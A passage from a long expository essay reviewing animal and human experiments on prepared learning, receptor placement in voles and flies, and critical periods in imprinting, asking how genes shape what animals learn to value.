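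Adult rats might have learned from ordinary meals that tastes predict stomach trouble. Domjan and Gemberling tested this possibility with one-day-old pups. Rats that young can't yet see or hear, so the researchers replaced the light and noise with the feel of a cardboard floor. Illness made the pups avoid the taste but not the cardboard, and shock made them avoid the cardboard but not the taste. The pups could still have learned this before birth, but a genetic explanation seems more likely.

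The effect is famous, but few experiments have tested it fully. Domjan estimated in 2015 that, of about three thousand published reports of learned taste aversions, fewer than a dozen tested both kinds of cue with both kinds of outcome. Five of those came from Domjan's own group.

### Has Garcia's effect stood up?

Heyes, Chater and Dwyer argue in *Sinking In* (2020) that evolution has often adapted peripheral processes, such as perception, attention, motivation and movement, to particular tasks but has done little to specialise the central processes of learning and inference. The peripheral processes are like a scanner and printer attached to a central computer.

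Heyes and colleagues cite experiments in which rats did learn the supposedly difficult links. Rats avoided a flavour paired with shock when the delay between the two was longer, and they learned to link other kinds of cue with illness when researchers measured stillness or avoidance of a place as well as drinking. In other work, an injection that causes nausea and one that causes pain put rats off a flavour equally quickly, but the rats made disgusted faces at a cue that predicted nausea and froze at one that predicted pain, whether or not the cue was a flavour. They conclude that evolution has specialised the responses to expected illness and expected pain rather than the learning itself.

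These experiments refute the claim that rats can't link light with illness or taste with shock. They are weaker evidence against the claim that some links form more easily than others under the same conditions. Domjan had already noted that the successes with taste and shock came from conditions very different from those of the original experiment. Miller had also looked for the effect in behaviour other than drinking. For example, after the spout was removed, shocked rats avoided its former location if licking had produced a light, but not if it had produced a taste. Rats that had been ill did the reverse. A difference in responses alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, since the response was the same in each case.

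The conclusion that Garcia's effect has failed therefore seems too strong, and Heyes and colleagues accept that the rat studies don't prove that learning is unspecialised. Many biologists still use the idea. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) cites Garcia's effect as a notable example of how evolution tunes learning, and *Prepared learning in plant–pollinator interactions* (2025) applies the concept to pollination.

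### Flies with different histories

Experiments on rats can show that learning is selective, but not that natural selection made it so. Aimee Dunlap, a biologist who has directly tested whether it did, told the University of Missouri–St. Louis news service (UMSL, 2014) that earlier explanations had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", or explaining with hindsight.

Dunlap's experiments rest on the idea that selection depends on *reliability*, or how often a past experience with a cue correctly predicts what will happen next. According to *Experimental Evolution and Mechanisms for Prepared Learning* (2022), animals should be prepared to learn about the cues that were reliable for their ancestors. In a simple version, a fly chooses which of two foods to lay its eggs on. The foods differ in colour and smell, and one of them tasted bitter earlier. If avoiding the bitter food's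 colour always leads to the good site and avoiding its smell does so half the time, flies that learn about colour will leave twice as many surviving offspring as flies that learn about smell.

A similar calculation shows when learning is worthwhile. If the same food is best in a share p of generations, a fly with a fixed preference for it succeeds with probability p. A fly that follows its own experience succeeds with probability q, the reliability of that experience, so learning does better when q is greater than p. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports an experiment that varied both p and q for 30 generations of fruit flies. As predicted, the combination of p and q determined whether learning evolved.

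Dunlap and David Stephens published the experiment on prepared learning in 2014. In each generation, flies encountered food laced with bitter quinine that had a particular colour and smell, such as blue food smelling of banana. The flies then laid eggs on food without quinine, and the researchers chose which eggs would hatch. In lines where colour was reliable and smell was not, the researchers kept only eggs laid away from the colour that had been paired with quinine, whatever the smell. In other lines, smell was the reliable cue. The full design crossed the reliability of colour with the reliability of smell.

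After 40 generations, flies from lines with reliable colour and unreliable smell learned about colour but not smell, while flies with the opposite history did the reverse. After the same meal of blue, banana-scented food made bitter with quinine, the first group would avoid blue and the second would avoid banana. This is direct evidence that selection can change what animals learn easily. The difference is hard to attribute to reward, because quinine was the bad outcome in every line. If selection had only made quinine more unpleasant, the flies should have become better at learning about both cues.

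It is less clear from the experiment what changed in the flies. A higher salience for colour and a lower one for smell would be enough to produce the result, without any readiness to link a particular pair. Dominic Dwyer made this objection in a 2015 reply, whose title says that evolved sensitivity to one kind of stimulus is not an example of prepared learning. Heyes and colleagues later proposed a test in which colour would predict quinine and the other cue would predict a change in temperature. Flies that evolved a readiness for these pairs should get better at learning them but not the swapped pairs, whereas flies that evolved better attention should improve with both cues and both outcomes. Researchers would need to breed new lines for this test, because Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations during the pandemic shutdown, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution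 of cognition*.

This uncertainty matters less for how genes shape values, because a change in salience would also act outside reward. A bigger limitation is that Dunlap and Stephens measured how readily flies learned, not what they would prefer after long experience. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the two populations would eventually have the same preferences if they met colours and smells separately, but could keep differing if blue food always smelled of banana.

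Selection can also improve learning more broadly. In an earlier experiment, Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki exposed flies to quinine in either orange or pineapple food, then bred only from eggs laid on the flavour that had been safe. The selected flies became quicker to link quinine with orange and pineapple, and also with tomato and apple, which were not used in the selection. The group that bred them traced the improvement to faster learning and longer memory, not to better detection or discrimination. This counts against a suggestion by Heyes and colleagues that the flies may simply have become better at tasting quinine or telling flavours apart. Iturralde (2018), in *Transcriptomics of learning*, adds that flies that had evolved better learning while laying eggs also learned better about smells in a T-shaped maze.

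Wild species can differ in similar ways. *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli* (Burns and Saltz, 2024) compared two fly species that separated roughly 250,000 to 413,000 years ago. *Drosophila simulans* uses many fruits, while *Drosophila sechellia* lives almost entirely on one toxic fruit, noni. After training, *D. sechellia* avoided flavours that had been paired with quinine but, unexpectedly, approached visual patterns that had been paired with it. *D. simulans* showed no sign of learning in either case. Both species avoided quinine itself to a similar degree, so a difference in reward is unlikely to explain these results. However, another study had found that *D. simulans* could learn to avoid smells paired with shock, so its failure here may be due more to the test than to the species.

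### Films for monkeys, shocks for people

Around 1990 Michael Cook and Susan Mineka used edited films to test prepared fear. In the films, a frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to toy snakes or to artificial flowers. Rhesus monkeys that saw a monkey fear snakes but stay calm near flowers became afraid of snakes. Those that saw the reverse became afraid of neither.

Cook and Mineka used the filmed snakes and flowers as cues for food to check whether the monkeys had just taken less notice of flowers. The monkeys learned at similar rates with both, so the difference seems to lie in the link between snakes and fear. But the monkeys might have been slightly wary of snakes before they saw any film, in which case the film could have strengthened an existing reaction rather than created a new one.

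Seligman's theory predicts that people will learn to fear snakes and spiders faster than flowers or shapes, lose the fear more slowly, and keep it even when told that the danger has passed. In a typical experiment, a mild electric shock follows one picture but not another, and electrodes measure how much the participant's skin sweats in response to each. The researchers then stop the shocks and measure how quickly the difference in sweating fades (*extinction*).

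Most of the argument has been about extinction. In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 27 tests of whether fear of snakes and spiders extinguishes more slowly. Only 10 gave a significant result, and the early successes came mainly from Arne Öhman's laboratory. Heyes and colleagues treat this as a failure of the prediction.

Del Giudice, however, points out in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that the count may be misleading, because small studies often miss effects that are real but weak. Del Giudice removed one study that had not run the relevant test and reclassified another as positive, which gave 11 significant results out of 26, and then examined the p-values of those 11. If there is no effect and no selective reporting, significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas a real effect makes them cluster near 0. They clustered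 enough to suggest that selective reporting did not fully explain the significant results.

The effect seems to be small. Del Giudice estimated its size at 0.035, or about 3.5% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors in the experiment. Without the studies from Öhman's group, the estimate fell to 0.012. A study needs 100 to 230 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.012, depending on how closely each person's responses to the two pictures correlate. The median study had 54, giving it only about a 27% to 54% chance. If all 26 tests had been that size, between 7 and 14 should have detected the effect, so the 11 that did are about what we would expect from a weak but real effect.

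Del Giudice calls the evidence far from conclusive and thinks the effect may be too weak to explain phobias. Ney, Luck and colleagues (2022) found some further support in *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, which pooled data from 157 people trained with angry or neutral faces. Participants learned to fear both equally quickly, but the response to angry faces took longer to extinguish. But Ney and colleagues also cite several studies in which simply telling people that the shocks had ended reduced prepared fears too. Seligman's theory therefore seems to be wrong that prepared fears resist instruction, though it may be right that they extinguish more slowly.

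### Meat and disgust

Fear studies usually compare different cues followed by the same shock, so it is hard to tell whether a cue is learned quickly because it is noticeable or because it is easily linked to the shock. Disgust experiments can vary the outcome as well as the cue. Food can carry disease, so people might be especially quick to link food with signs of infection.

*Four studies yield limited evidence for prepared (disgust) learning via evaluative conditioning* (Çınar, Perone and Tybur, 2024) tested this in four preregistered studies with 1,349 participants in total. Participants saw meat alongside images that suggested infection, were unpleasant for other reasons, were neutral, or were pleasant. The comparison items were plants in two studies and abstract shapes in the other two. Participants then rated the items, and two of the studies also used an indirect measure of liking.

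People came to dislike things they had seen paired with unpleasant images, but the individual studies gave inconsistent evidence of a special link between food and infection. When Çınar and colleagues combined all four studies, images of infection lowered ratings of meat more than other unpleasant images did. Prepared learning could explain this, but so could the infection images simply being more unpleasant. Evidence of a prepared link would require the extra effect to be larger for meat than for shapes. Any such bias in adults is probably weak, at least when they learn from pictures on a screen.

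### Looking at snakes

If people learn to fear snakes and flowers in much the same way, something else must explain why snake phobias are so much more common than phobias of electrical sockets. Heyes and colleagues think attention explains the difference. Anything a person has learned to see as a threat attracts attention, but snakes and spiders do so without any learning. In conditioning experiments, people turned their attention to pictures of these animals even before the first shock.

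In one experiment, Peter Lovibond and colleagues tried to separate attention from learning. Participants first saw four pictures one at a time and learned that two of them came with shocks. They then saw the pictures in pairs, such as a snake with a mushroom and a mountain with a flower, and one picture in each pair had come with shocks. For half the participants that included the snake, and for the other half the mushroom.

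If people learn about snakes better, the snake pair should cause a stronger response than the other pair only when the snake had come with shocks. If snakes merely attract attention, the response should be stronger whether or not the snake had come with shocks. It was stronger in both cases, which is good evidence that attention plays a part but doesn't rule out a small additional advantage in learning. A single experiment could miss such an advantage as easily as many of those in Åhs's review. Attention also can't easily explain why Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned about flowers normally when the outcome was food.

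Studies of infants help to distinguish attention from innate fear. The heart rates of babies aged six to nine months drop more when they watch snakes than when they watch elephants. Heyes and colleagues interpret this as a sign of attention, because the heart slows with interest rather than fear. If so, the evidence does not fit a narrow reward function that makes the sight of snakes innately unpleasant to babies. One could still describe the attention as a small reward for looking, but that would not explain why people later avoid snakes.

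Attention to snakes could still lead to a lasting aversion. A child who notices snakes especially readily may be scared enough by a single fright to avoid them, and will then miss the harmless encounters that could have weakened the fear. If the child's family kept a pet snake, avoiding snakes would be harder and the fear would probably fade.

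## Experiments that change brain wiring or receptor placement

The simulated cheetahs had the same reward and differed only in their starting connections, yet they learned different gaits. Researchers can run similar comparisons in live animals by changing one part of the brain's layout and observing what the animal then prefers. That layout includes the placement of *receptors*, the proteins through which a cell responds to a chemical signal. Two animals can release the same hormone but respond differently because their receptors are in different places. The best-studied examples are voles, small rodents whose species differ sharply in how they treat their mates.

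### A receptor moved into the forebrain

Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while meadow voles live alone and mate with several partners. In male prairie voles, the hormone vasopressin helps pair bonds form. It acts partly in the ventral pallidum, a forebrain region in the reward circuitry, where prairie voles have many more vasopressin receptors than meadow voles. The receptor gene is more than 99% identical across vole species, and the difference in receptor numbers seems to come from nearby DNA that controls which cells use the gene.

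In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to deliver the prairie vole's receptor gene to the ventral pallidum of adult male meadow voles. In 11 males the injection reached its target and roughly tripled the density of receptors, to about the level of a prairie vole. Another 11 males received an irrelevant gene, and in 9 more the injection missed the target. Each male spent 24 hours with a sexually receptive female, then had three hours in which he could huddle with her or with an unfamiliar female.

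All 11 treated males spent more time huddling with their partner than with the stranger, compared with 12 of 20 controls. If each treated male had only a 60% chance of doing so, like the controls, all 11 would prefer their partner in about one in 280 experiments. The treated males did not huddle with strangers more than the controls did, so they had not simply become more sociable. The researchers did not identify the missed injections until after the behavioural tests, which is a weakness, but the males given the irrelevant gene showed no significant preference either.

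The treatment did not give meadow voles all the behavior of prairie voles. Treated males approached pups sooner and stayed closer to them, but they did not retrieve them any sooner or spend more time touching them. The two species also differ in many other genes. *Comparative neurotranscriptomics reveal widespread species differences associated with bonding* reports that the vast majority of the genes it measured differed in activity between prairie and meadow voles that had never mated.

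The same receptor also explains little of the variation among individual prairie voles. In *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles*, Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues (2018) found large differences in how strongly males preferred their partners. These differences were not heritable, and receptor density was only weakly related to social behaviour. A gene can therefore have a large effect when an experimenter changes it a lot, yet contribute little to ordinary variation within a species.

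### More pleasure or better recognition

The ventral pallidum is part of a reward circuit, so the new receptors could have made something more rewarding. Lim and colleagues instead propose that the receptors help the male link the reward of sex with the smell of one particular female. They point out that mice without this receptor have trouble telling individuals apart, and that extra receptors make rats remember each other for longer.

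The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows how these explanations differ. Suppose a male's learned value for a female is the sum of two weights, one for females in general and one for her individual smell. Mating brings a reward of 10. The two cues always occur together in the partner, so their weights divide the 10 in proportion to their learning rates. A stranger's value comes only from the general cue, because her smell is new to the male. Assume that an untreated meadow vole learns the general cue nine times as fast as the individual smell.

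| What the receptor changes | Value of partner | Value of stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 |
| Mating becomes half as rewarding again | 15 | 13.5 |
| Individual smell is learned as fast as the general cue | 10 | 5 |

Both changes widen the gap between partner and stranger, but only the change in learning rate does so without altering the reward. Greater pleasure from mating should also make strangers more attractive, and perhaps make the males mate more. The treated males showed neither effect, which favours the explanation based on recognition. This evidence is fairly weak because huddling time measures value imprecisely, and a male who is with his partner can't be with the stranger.

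The receptors might also make the company of any familiar animal pleasant. That would be a change in a wide reward function.

When Lim and colleagues gave the males a drug that blocks a dopamine receptor before they met the female, the males did not prefer their partners. The same drug stops prairie voles from forming a preference. The new preference therefore needs dopamine, but all three explanations predict this, because a male who links a smell with the reward of sex needs the reward signal just as much as a male who finds sex more rewarding.

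Moving a receptor always changes the brain's physical architecture. It also changes reward if the same event, in an animal in the same bodily state, now produces a larger or smaller reward signal. A receptor's location alone is therefore not enough to classify it as reward or architecture. Under Lim and colleagues' explanation, moving the receptor doesn't change the size of the reward signal, so the receptor would be a non-reward channel.

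The experiment doesn't fully show that the receptors shaped what the males learned, because the receptors were still in place when the males made their choice. A follow-up could let the bond form and then block the receptors with a drug. If the male still preferred his partner, the receptors had shaped what he learned. If the preference disappeared and came back when the drug wore off, they were probably affecting how pleasant or recognisable she was to him when he chose.

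### Voles without oxytocin receptors

Oxytocin is a close chemical relative of vasopressin. Prairie voles have many oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward circuitry, and promiscuous voles have far fewer. In earlier studies, drugs that block these receptors prevented pair bonding and doses of oxytocin encouraged it, so the receptor seemed essential.

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* by editing the receptor gene in one-cell embryos. They bred three lines of voles, each with a different mutation, and confirmed that none had working receptors. Each vole then lived with an ordinary vole of the opposite sex for seven days. Males and females of all three lines preferred to huddle with their partner. The tests covered 106 mutants, two kinds of apparatus and three laboratories.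 Mutant parents also cared for their pups, but fewer pups of mutant mothers survived to weaning, and the survivors weighed less.

Seven days is long enough for slow learners to catch up. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025) tested one of the mutant lines earlier, in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*. Ordinary females prefer their partner after six hours together and ordinary males after five days, but the mutants showed no preference at those times. Mutant females preferred their partner by the end of a day, and mutant males by the end of a week.

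*Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) reports partly different results from the same line of voles in the same laboratory. All ten mutant females preferred their partner after only six hours. Of nine mutant males tested after five days, five strongly preferred the partner and three strongly preferred the stranger, while all ten ordinary males preferred the partner. Sharma and colleagues found mutant females unusually friendly to strangers, but Long and colleagues found that they kept away from them. The reason for the mismatch is unclear, though the groups were small and the voles in the later study had optical fibres implanted in their brains.

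Those fibres recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens. In the mutant males, but not in ordinary males, activity while sniffing the female at the first meeting predicted whether they would prefer her five days later. Long and colleagues suggest that the receptor normally leads males with different first reactions towards the same outcome. If so, the gene makes preferences depend less on how a first meeting goes. The correlation comes from only six mutant males, and the researchers advise caution.

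The delay in partner preference doesn't pass the test for a non-reward channel, because the mutants eventually catch up. The delay could still matter in the wild if a vole has only a short time with a possible mate.

Friendliness towards strangers is a better candidate, because Sharma and colleagues still found it in both sexes after bonding. But the mutants lacked the receptor both while bonding and when they met the strangers. They may have learned something different about the partner, or they may have found strangers less unpleasant, which would be a difference in reward. Switching the gene off only while the bond forms, then restoring it before the animal meets a stranger, would help to separate these possibilities.

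### Why drugs and mutations disagree

Berendzen and colleagues offer several explanations for the conflict with the drug studies. The drugs may also have acted on other receptors. A vole that never had the oxytocin receptor may develop a substitute, or oxytocin may act through vasopressin receptors instead.

Side effects of receptor-blocking drugs can't be the whole explanation because, as Long and colleagues note, reducing the activity of the receptor gene in the nucleus accumbens also disrupts pair bonding. Extra oxytocin is also unlikely to compensate for the missing receptor, since Sharma and colleagues found that the mutants had fewer neurons producing oxytocin and vasopressin in the hypothalamus, although they examined only three animals in each group. Losing the receptor seems to alter how the brain develops, as well as removing one place where oxytocin can act.

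The brain does not always compensate for a missing receptor. In *The deletion of the arginine vasopressin 1a receptor*, Aspesi, Sambor and colleagues (2025) describe hamsters that lacked this vasopressin receptor for life and were more aggressive than their littermates.

Differences in when the voles were tested may explain much of the conflict. Blocking the oxytocin receptor for just the first few hours of cohabitation delays a prairie vole's preference for its partner, and Sharma and colleagues saw the same delay in the mutants. The receptor will therefore seem necessary if voles are tested soon after pairing, but not if they are tested a week later. Long and colleagues favour this explanation, though their own mutant females showed no delay.

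### Vole friendships

Prairie voles also form selective bonds with animals of the same sex. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* describes a 2025 study in which Annaliese Beery's group at the University of California, Berkeley, tested mutant voles without oxytocin receptors. The mutants formed friendships more slowly, and their friendships were less stable. When the researchers put familiar pairs into a group with new voles, the mutants soon lost interest in their original companion.

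In another test, a vole could press a lever to reach either its companion or a stranger. Mutants pressed about equally often for both. Lever pressing measures value more directly than huddling does, because the animal has to work for access. Beery concludes that oxytocin supports specific relationships rather than sociability in general.

That conclusion fits a change in how the mutants learn about individuals, like the faster learning of an individual's smell in the vasopressin example. It also fits the mutants lacking a reward for familiar company. The lever test can't distinguish these explanations, since either would leave the mutants valuing a friend no more than a stranger. But these mutants had lived with their companions from weaning to adulthood, so lack of experience is a less convincing explanation than it was for mates after six hours together.

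Zoe Donaldson, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that results from animals missing a gene from birth deserve "a pinch of salt", because nobody knows how far their brains adapt to its absence. Changing the brain in adulthood avoids this problem. In unpublished work, researchers in Thomas McHugh's laboratory in Japan stimulated neurons that run from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, to the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the brain's reward circuitry. A vole stimulated while caged with a less-liked companion came to prefer that companion to an established friend. This experiment also doesn't show whether the stimulation changed memory or reward.

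Oxytocin's effects also depend on where in the brain it acts. Beery's group has unpublished evidence that injecting it near the amygdala makes meadow voles *less* likely to reject strangers. A gene that moved receptors between the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens might therefore change how exclusive an animal's attachments are, even if the total number of receptors stayed the same.

### A fly's preference for a toxic fruit

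The fly *Drosophila sechellia* lays its eggs almost exclusively on noni fruit. The two acids that give ripe noni its smell repel the fly's close relatives. In *Odorant-Binding Proteins OBP57d and OBP57e Affect Taste Perception and Host-Plant Preference*, Matsuo, Sugaya and colleagues (2007) traced part of this difference between the species to two neighbouring genes for proteins that bind such chemicals.

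The researchers removed both genes from *Drosophila melanogaster*, the common laboratory fly, and gave some of these flies the genes from *D. sechellia* and others the genes from its relative *D. simulans*. The flies' choice of where to lay eggs shifted towards that of the donor species. Since the rest of the flies' genome came from *D. melanogaster*, this is strong evidence that the two genes affect the preference.

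The proteins are in the flies' feet, which can taste. According to *Chemosensation and Evolution of Drosophila Host Plant Selection*, four extra letters of DNA disable one of the genes in *D. sechellia*, which helps remove an aversion to the taste of noni. Other changes affect smell. Álvarez-Ocaña, Shahandeh and colleagues (2023) found in *Odor-regulated oviposition behavior in an ecological specialist* that *D. sechellia* almost stopped laying eggs when it could not smell, while *D. melanogaster* did not. They conclude that smell permits egg-laying and taste then directs it to noni. Sight, texture and the presence of other flies did not explain the choice.

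A narrow reward function depends on "present sensory input", so whether the taste gene changes it depends on what counts as input. If the input is the chemical touching the fly's foot, the reward function differs between the species, because the same chemical is unpleasant to only one of them. If the input is the signal travelling along the nerve, both species may have the same rule, "this signal is bad", and *D. sechellia* never receives the signal.

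It makes more sense to treat the reward function as starting from the chemical. Otherwise, even a gene that stopped a person from tasting bitterness would count as acting outside reward, although it removes one of the most familiar innate punishments. If the function starts from the chemical, the simplest classification of the lost aversion to noni is a change in the narrow reward function. But the fly may avoid the acids by reflex, without any reward signal, and its dependence on smell for egg-laying looks even more like a built-in response. If so, the preference is innate and outside reward, but it isn't an example of genes changing what an animal learns to value.

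Rearing could also contribute to the difference between species, since most wild *D. sechellia* grow up on noni. Burns and Saltz reared *D. sechellia* and *D. simulans* on the same standard food. Before training, inbred lines differed in their responses to the test stimuli, which included imitation noni, but the two species did not differ overall. Other studies found that *D. sechellia* strongly prefers noni, which suggests that the result depends on whether the fly is feeding or laying eggs, or on how closely the test food resembles the fruit.

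### Nests in deer mice

Deer mice of the genus *Peromyscus* also differ in parental care. In one species both parents care for the young, while in another, *P. maniculatus*, mating is promiscuous and only the mother cares for them. In 2017, Andres Bendesky and colleagues crossed the two species and looked for stretches of DNA associated with parental behaviour in the descendants. They linked nest building to two regions, one of which contains the gene for vasopressin itself. That gene was about three times as active in the less parental species.

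Wild populations can differ for reasons unrelated to genes. The review *Behavioral genetics and genomics* reports that island and mainland deer mice differ greatly in aggression in the wild, but that this difference showed no heritable component when researchers reared the offspring of wild mice in the same laboratory. The difference in parental care has passed a stricter test, because it was inherited along with particular pieces of DNA in a cross.

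*Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice*, a 2025 atlas of brain cells, compared a part of the hypothalamus important for mating and parenting across deer mouse species. Four cell types differed in number between the species, and three of those have clear links to parental behaviour, including the cells that make vasopressin and oxytocin. The species therefore differ in cell numbers as well as in how active a gene is.

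More vasopressin goes with less nest building in these mice, whereas in male prairie voles vasopressin promotes both bonding and care of the young. The hormone's effect depends on the layout of the circuits that release it and respond to it.

It is unclear whether any of this changes what the mice value. A better nest, like the long burrows of other deer mice, could come from a stronger reward for building, greater concern for pups or a motor pattern that needs neither. Measuring how hard each species will work for nesting material or access to pups would be more informative than measuring nests. The existing evidence is good that the difference in parental behaviour is inherited, but it doesn't show whether the difference arises through reward.

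### Ferrets with rerouted vision

All these cases involve receptors, cells or chemicals in specialised circuits. Surgeons have changed wiring on a larger scale in newborn hamsters and ferrets, in the kind of rerouting experiment that Elman and colleagues cite. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how the surgeon damages a midbrain area that normally receives fibres from the eyes, and cuts the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay on the way to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grow into the relay, which passes visual signals to the auditory cortex.

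Researchers later trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. After the researchers destroyed the ordinary visual relay, the ferrets relied mainly on the new path but still recognised lights as visual. They lost this ability when the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, which shows that the ability depended on that tissue.

This shows that the source of a region's input strongly influences what the region learns to do. *Against cortical reorganisation* argues that the result shows less than people often suppose. Detecting a light is a simple task that many kinds of tissue could do, and the behavioural test did not require the ferrets to use finer visual features, such as the angle of a line. Auditory cortex may have applied its usual processing to a new signal without gaining all the abilities of visual cortex.

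The experiment also didn't measure preferences. The trainers decided which response was correct, so the ferrets' success shows only what they could tell apart. Large-scale wiring could still affect values by determining which differences reach the parts of the brain that learn values.

Suppose two animals eat red berries, which bring a reward of 10, and brown berries, which bring 2. Both animals find the two kinds equally often and can distinguish them only by colour. One animal's wiring carries colour information to the part of the brain that learns the value of food, so it learns values of 10 and 2 and picks the red berries. The other animal's wiring loses this information, so it learns a single value of about 6 for both kinds and has no preference. More experience doesn't remove this difference, even though each kind of berry brings both animals the same reward. Genes that caused such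 a difference in wiring would shape values without changing reward, unlike the silenced taste gene in *D. sechellia*, which seems to remove the unpleasant signal itself.

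## Rearing experiments on critical periods

The example of Mira showed that a critical period can, in theory, leave a lasting preference that no narrow reward function explains. To find out whether real animals learn this way, researchers give young animals the same experience at different ages, or use a drug or hormone to change when a learning period ends. They then test what the animals prefer.

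### How a window opens and closes

Most of what is known about the cells involved comes from the visual cortex. If one eye of a young mouse is kept closed for several days, neurons that responded to both eyes start responding mainly to the open one, and the closed eye can permanently lose sharp vision. The same treatment has much less effect in adults. *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity* dates the start of this critical period in rodents to about 20 days after birth.

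The critical period begins when inhibition matures. Inhibitory neurons quieten other neurons, mostly by releasing the chemical GABA. In 1998 Takao Hensch and colleagues found that closing an eye early in life did not change the visual cortex of mice that lacked one of the enzymes that make GABA. A drug that strengthens GABA's effect restored the normal response. *Parvalbumin cells*, which control how strongly their neighbours respond, seem to matter most. According to *Chondroitin Sulfate Is Required for Onset and Offset of Critical Period Plasticity*, they react to an imbalance between the two eyes and so trigger the rewiring.

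The critical period ends as inhibition strengthens further. *Visual Cortex Plasticity* describes mice that make extra BDNF, a protein that helps neurons mature. Their inhibitory circuits developed early, and their critical period ended early. Nets of protein and sugar around the parvalbumin cells also physically restrict plasticity. *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* reports that the period reopened when researchers broke down these nets in adult animals.

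A change in one gene can therefore stop a learning period from starting or make it end earlier. Reward is an unlikely explanation, because closing an eye gives the cortex no information about what is good or bad. But a cortex's bias toward one eye is not a value, so evidence about values has to come from learning periods that leave an animal preferring one thing to another.

### Attraction and attachment in chicks

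The best-known of these is filial imprinting in chicks, Cannell's model case for proxy matching. McCabe's *Filial Imprinting* (2026) reviews evidence that imprinting involves an innate bias and a separate learning process. The bias attracts chicks to things that look or move like animals. It is strongest for the head and neck of a hen, but crude enough that chicks also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator. The learning depends on a small region of the forebrain, and chicks can't imprint if surgeons remove it first. A nerve poison that impairs imprinting leaves the attraction to hens intact.

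Experimenters often measure this learning with a rotating red box and a rotating blue cylinder, which untrained chicks find about equally attractive. They train some chicks with each object and later offer every chick both. Fifteen minutes of training produces a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour produces about the same preference score, but the preference better withstands exposure to the other object. With enough exposure, imprinting can affect behaviour at least until the start of adulthood.

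Chicks' preference for a familiar object also depends on when they rest after training. In one experiment, chicks that rested from the fifth to the eleventh hour after training began, and were disturbed afterwards, made 85% of their approaches towards the familiar object. Chicks that were disturbed during those hours and rested afterwards made 56%, close to the 50% expected from no preference.

Researchers can separate age from experience by keeping chicks in the dark before training. These chicks can still imprint for about three days after hatching, but by the fourth day the same training normally leaves no preference. A thyroid hormone called T3 helps to set these limits. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that injecting T3 into chicks four to six days old restores their ability to imprint after about half an hour. Interfering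 with thyroid hormone production just before hatching impairs imprinting, according to *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*.

McCabe notes that T3 injections no longer help after about ten days, so T3 can't be the only thing controlling the sensitive period. GABA is involved too. A drug that boosts one type of GABA receptor suppresses imprinting on the first day, and a drug that blocks the same type extends the sensitive period on the fourth day. In the mouse visual cortex, by contrast, too little GABA prevents the critical period from opening.

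### What the hormone changes

In the injection experiments, chicks of the same age receive the same training with the same object, and whether they form an attachment depends on the hormone T3. In the original work, T3 affected what chicks acquired during training but did not directly alter their choices during the test, so it doesn't simply make a familiar object more pleasant when they choose. Injecting dopamine into the same forebrain region did not reopen the critical period.

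Some evidence suggests that the hormone also affects learning in general. In *Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks*, imprinted chicks did better than unimprinted ones at tasks where the correct choice changed partway through.

But T3 might also make objects more attractive during training, which would give the chick more reward to learn from. Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019), in *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, raised chicks in darkness and then showed them two moving discs, one at a constant speed and one that sped up and slowed down. On the day of hatching, the chicks did 59% of their running towards the disc that changed speed. Two days later they did 49%, although the older chicks ran more overall. Experience can't explain the decline, since they had seen nothing in between. *Resurgence of an Inborn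 Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* reports that T3 brings this attraction back. Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, link T3 to a preference for a walking animal's movements, which appears after imprinting.

Age therefore probably changes both what attracts a chick and how well it learns. The attraction could be a reward or only a reflex, but neither explains why the chick stays attached after the attraction ends. If the chick could still learn as freely as before, the value it learned to place on a red box should fade, because the box brings it nothing. Either the period for this learning has ended, as it had for Mira and her caregiver, or the familiar box has become rewarding in itself, which would make the reward function wide.

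### Breeding birds with different first choices

Selection experiments show that birds inherit differences in imprinting, which the evidence above does not. *Sources of Individual Variations in the Naive Approach Preferences of Quail Chicks* (Kovach, 1978) describes two lines of Japanese quail, one bred for approaching blue lights and the other for approaching red. In each generation of each line, the researchers tested about 3,000 newly hatched chicks and bred from 320. Each chick made 14 choices between a blue and a red light. The table gives the percentage of blue choices after eight generations of selection, with unselected birds for comparison.

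| Age at test | Blue line | Unselected | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 89% | 66% | 45% |
| 27 hours | 83% | 56% | 24% |
| 47 hours | 76% | 46% | 30% |

Kovach rejects the possibility that the lines differed in color preference because selection had made one develop more slowly than the other. Unselected chicks do like blue less as they get older, but the two lines differed widely at every age and changed with age to a similar extent. Selection had not worked through brightness either, since both lines preferred the brighter of two white lights. *Mendelian units of inheritance control color preferences in quail chicks* (1980) reports that crosses in later generations suggested between four and eight inherited units.

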